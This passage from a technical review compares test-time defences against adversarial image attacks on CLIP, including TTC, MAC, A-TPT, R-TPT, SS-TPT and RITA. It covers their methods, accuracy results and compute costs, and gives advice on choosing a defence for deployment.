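Here $f(x)$ is the image feature and $\epsilon_{\text{ca}}$ is the counterattack budget. An attack moves an image's feature to the wrong place, so pushing it away from there should help. However, the formula doesn't direct the feature towards the correct class, and the same push could do damage on a clean image. TTC therefore first adds a little random noise, measures how far the feature moves and uses that distance to decide whether to counterattack.

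Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found that TTC works much better against weak attacks than strong ones. On Caltech101, it scored 78.8% under a one-step attack at 1/255 and 26.3% under a 100-step attack at 4/255. Hai and colleagues also measured low scores at 4/255. With ViT-B/32, TTC scored 22.7% on Caltech101 and averaged 6.9% over eight datasets. With ViT-B/16, the average was 4.5%.

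Kim and Um give two reasons for the failure. TTC takes its direction from the feature of the original attacked image, which a strong attack makes unreliable. It also makes an all-or-nothing decision based on the effect of random noise, which is a poor indicator of how badly the image is corrupted.

Their own method, MAC, tries to fix both problems:

1. Make several views of the image with small geometric changes, colour changes, blur and noise, and keep the original as one of them.
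2. Starting from random noise, compute a counterattack $\delta_i$ for each view $v_i$.
3. Augment each view once more and measure the relative change in its feature, $d_i$, which Kim and Um call the corruption degree.
4. Scale each counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1 and add it to its view:

$$v_i' = v_i + w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_i - \tau_{\text{thres}}}{\tau_{\text{temp}}}\right), \qquad d_i = \frac{\|f(T_i'(v_i)) - f(v_i)\|_2}{\|f(v_i)\|_2}.$$

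5. Average the similarities between the altered views and each class text, and choose the class with the highest average.

$T_i'$ is the extra augmentation and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A view whose corruption degree equals the threshold $\tau_{\text{thres}}$ gets half of its counterattack, and $\tau_{\text{temp}}$ sets how sharply the weight changes around that point. On ImageNet, the average corruption degree rose steadily with the strength of the attack, which supports using it to weight the counterattack. The corruption degree is similar to SS-TPT's stability score, but SS-TPT gives an unstable view less influence on the prediction, while MAC applies more of the counterattack to it.

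Kim and Um describe step 2 as a joint counterattack guided by all the views. The objective is the Frobenius norm of the change in all the features, and its square is a sum over views:

$$\|f(\mathbf{v}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - f(\mathbf{v})\|_F^2 = \sum_i \|f(v_i+\delta_i) - f(v_i)\|_2^2 .$$

Each term depends on one view's perturbation, and each perturbation has its own budget, so the best solution is to run TTC's counterattack separately on every view. The views don't affect one another until the final average.

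MAC scored 82.0% on Caltech101 under the weak attack and 80.6% under the strong one, with 90.9% on clean images. The clean accuracy suggests the model was ViT-B/32, since undefended CLIP scores 91.4% with that version and 94.0% with ViT-B/16. If so, MAC does slightly better under the strong attack than A-TPT (79.8%) and R-TPT (76.4%), though comparisons between papers call for caution.

Much of MAC's improvement over TTC may come from averaging the views. Hai and colleagues' averaging baseline, which uses no counterattack, scored 74.9% on Caltech101 with ViT-B/32. MAC's augmentations seem milder than random cropping, so averaging alone might achieve less with them. Comparing MAC with and without step 2 on the same views would show how much that step adds.

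MAC's computation doesn't grow with the number of classes, because the text features stay fixed. With $N$ views and $K$ counterattack steps, MAC needs roughly $N(2K+3)$ image encodings, counting each backward pass as one. Five views and four steps would take about 55 encodings, compared with about 564 for R-TPT on ImageNet. Kim and Um also report that MAC runs faster and uses less memory than R-TPT, and it can process several users' images together.

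### Choosing a defence

For a task with no labels, a modest number of classes and mostly ordinary attackers, A-TPT has the best published combination of clean and robust accuracy on vision transformers. SS-TPT is the safer choice for ResNet-50, where A-TPT hardly improves on R-TPT. Deployers should first test either method on a sample of their own clean images, because average results can hide losses in accuracy.

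Labelled images help most where CLIP performs poorly and crops cut out the subject. On EuroSAT with ResNet-50, an adversarially trained prompt on the TeCoA encoder reached 32.9% clean accuracy, compared with 23.7% for CLIP and 21.2% for R-TPT. On cars, the same approach reached only 33.9%, compared with 58.1% for R-TPT, so having labels doesn't always justify adversarial training. A team that uses it should start from an encoder that keeps more clean accuracy, such as FARE, and generate its test attacks against the finished model.

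With hundreds or thousands of classes, plain averaging with stored class descriptions is a better starting point than updating a text prompt for every image. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues measured 68.8% clean and 54.4% robust accuracy for plain averaging. R-TPT's accuracy is almost the same, at 69.1% and 54.4%, but it takes about nine times as much computation. MAC also suits this case, but it needs independent testing.

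When latency is tight, reducing the number of views usually loses less accuracy than switching to a faster but weaker method such as TTC. SS-TPT works well with 15 augmented views. On pets, cutting A-TPT from 64 views to 16 lowers robust accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.8%, while the time per image falls from 2.71 to 0.53 seconds on an RTX 4090. Both methods still spend time encoding text, so a fast service with many classes should leave out the prompt update.

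For a stream of images from different users, the prompt should reset after every image. On the most plausible reading of RITA's results, its cache adds well under a point, which is too little to justify letting one user's images affect another's predictions. RITA can run without the cache or with a separate cache for each user.

Most of the scores above come from attacks that ignore the defence, so choosing a defence against an attacker who knows about it requires a different approach. Zhu and colleagues tested RITA against an attack that takes its augmentations into account, but RITA scored 53.4%, higher than its 52.7% under ordinary PGD, so that attack was probably too weak. SS-TPT has the most relevant test, though only on two datasets with ResNet-50. A deployer who expects informed attackers should start with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, add view averaging or SS-TPT, and attack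 the complete system before relying on it. If the test-time part adds no robustness under that attack, the encoder alone is the better choice because it needs less compute.
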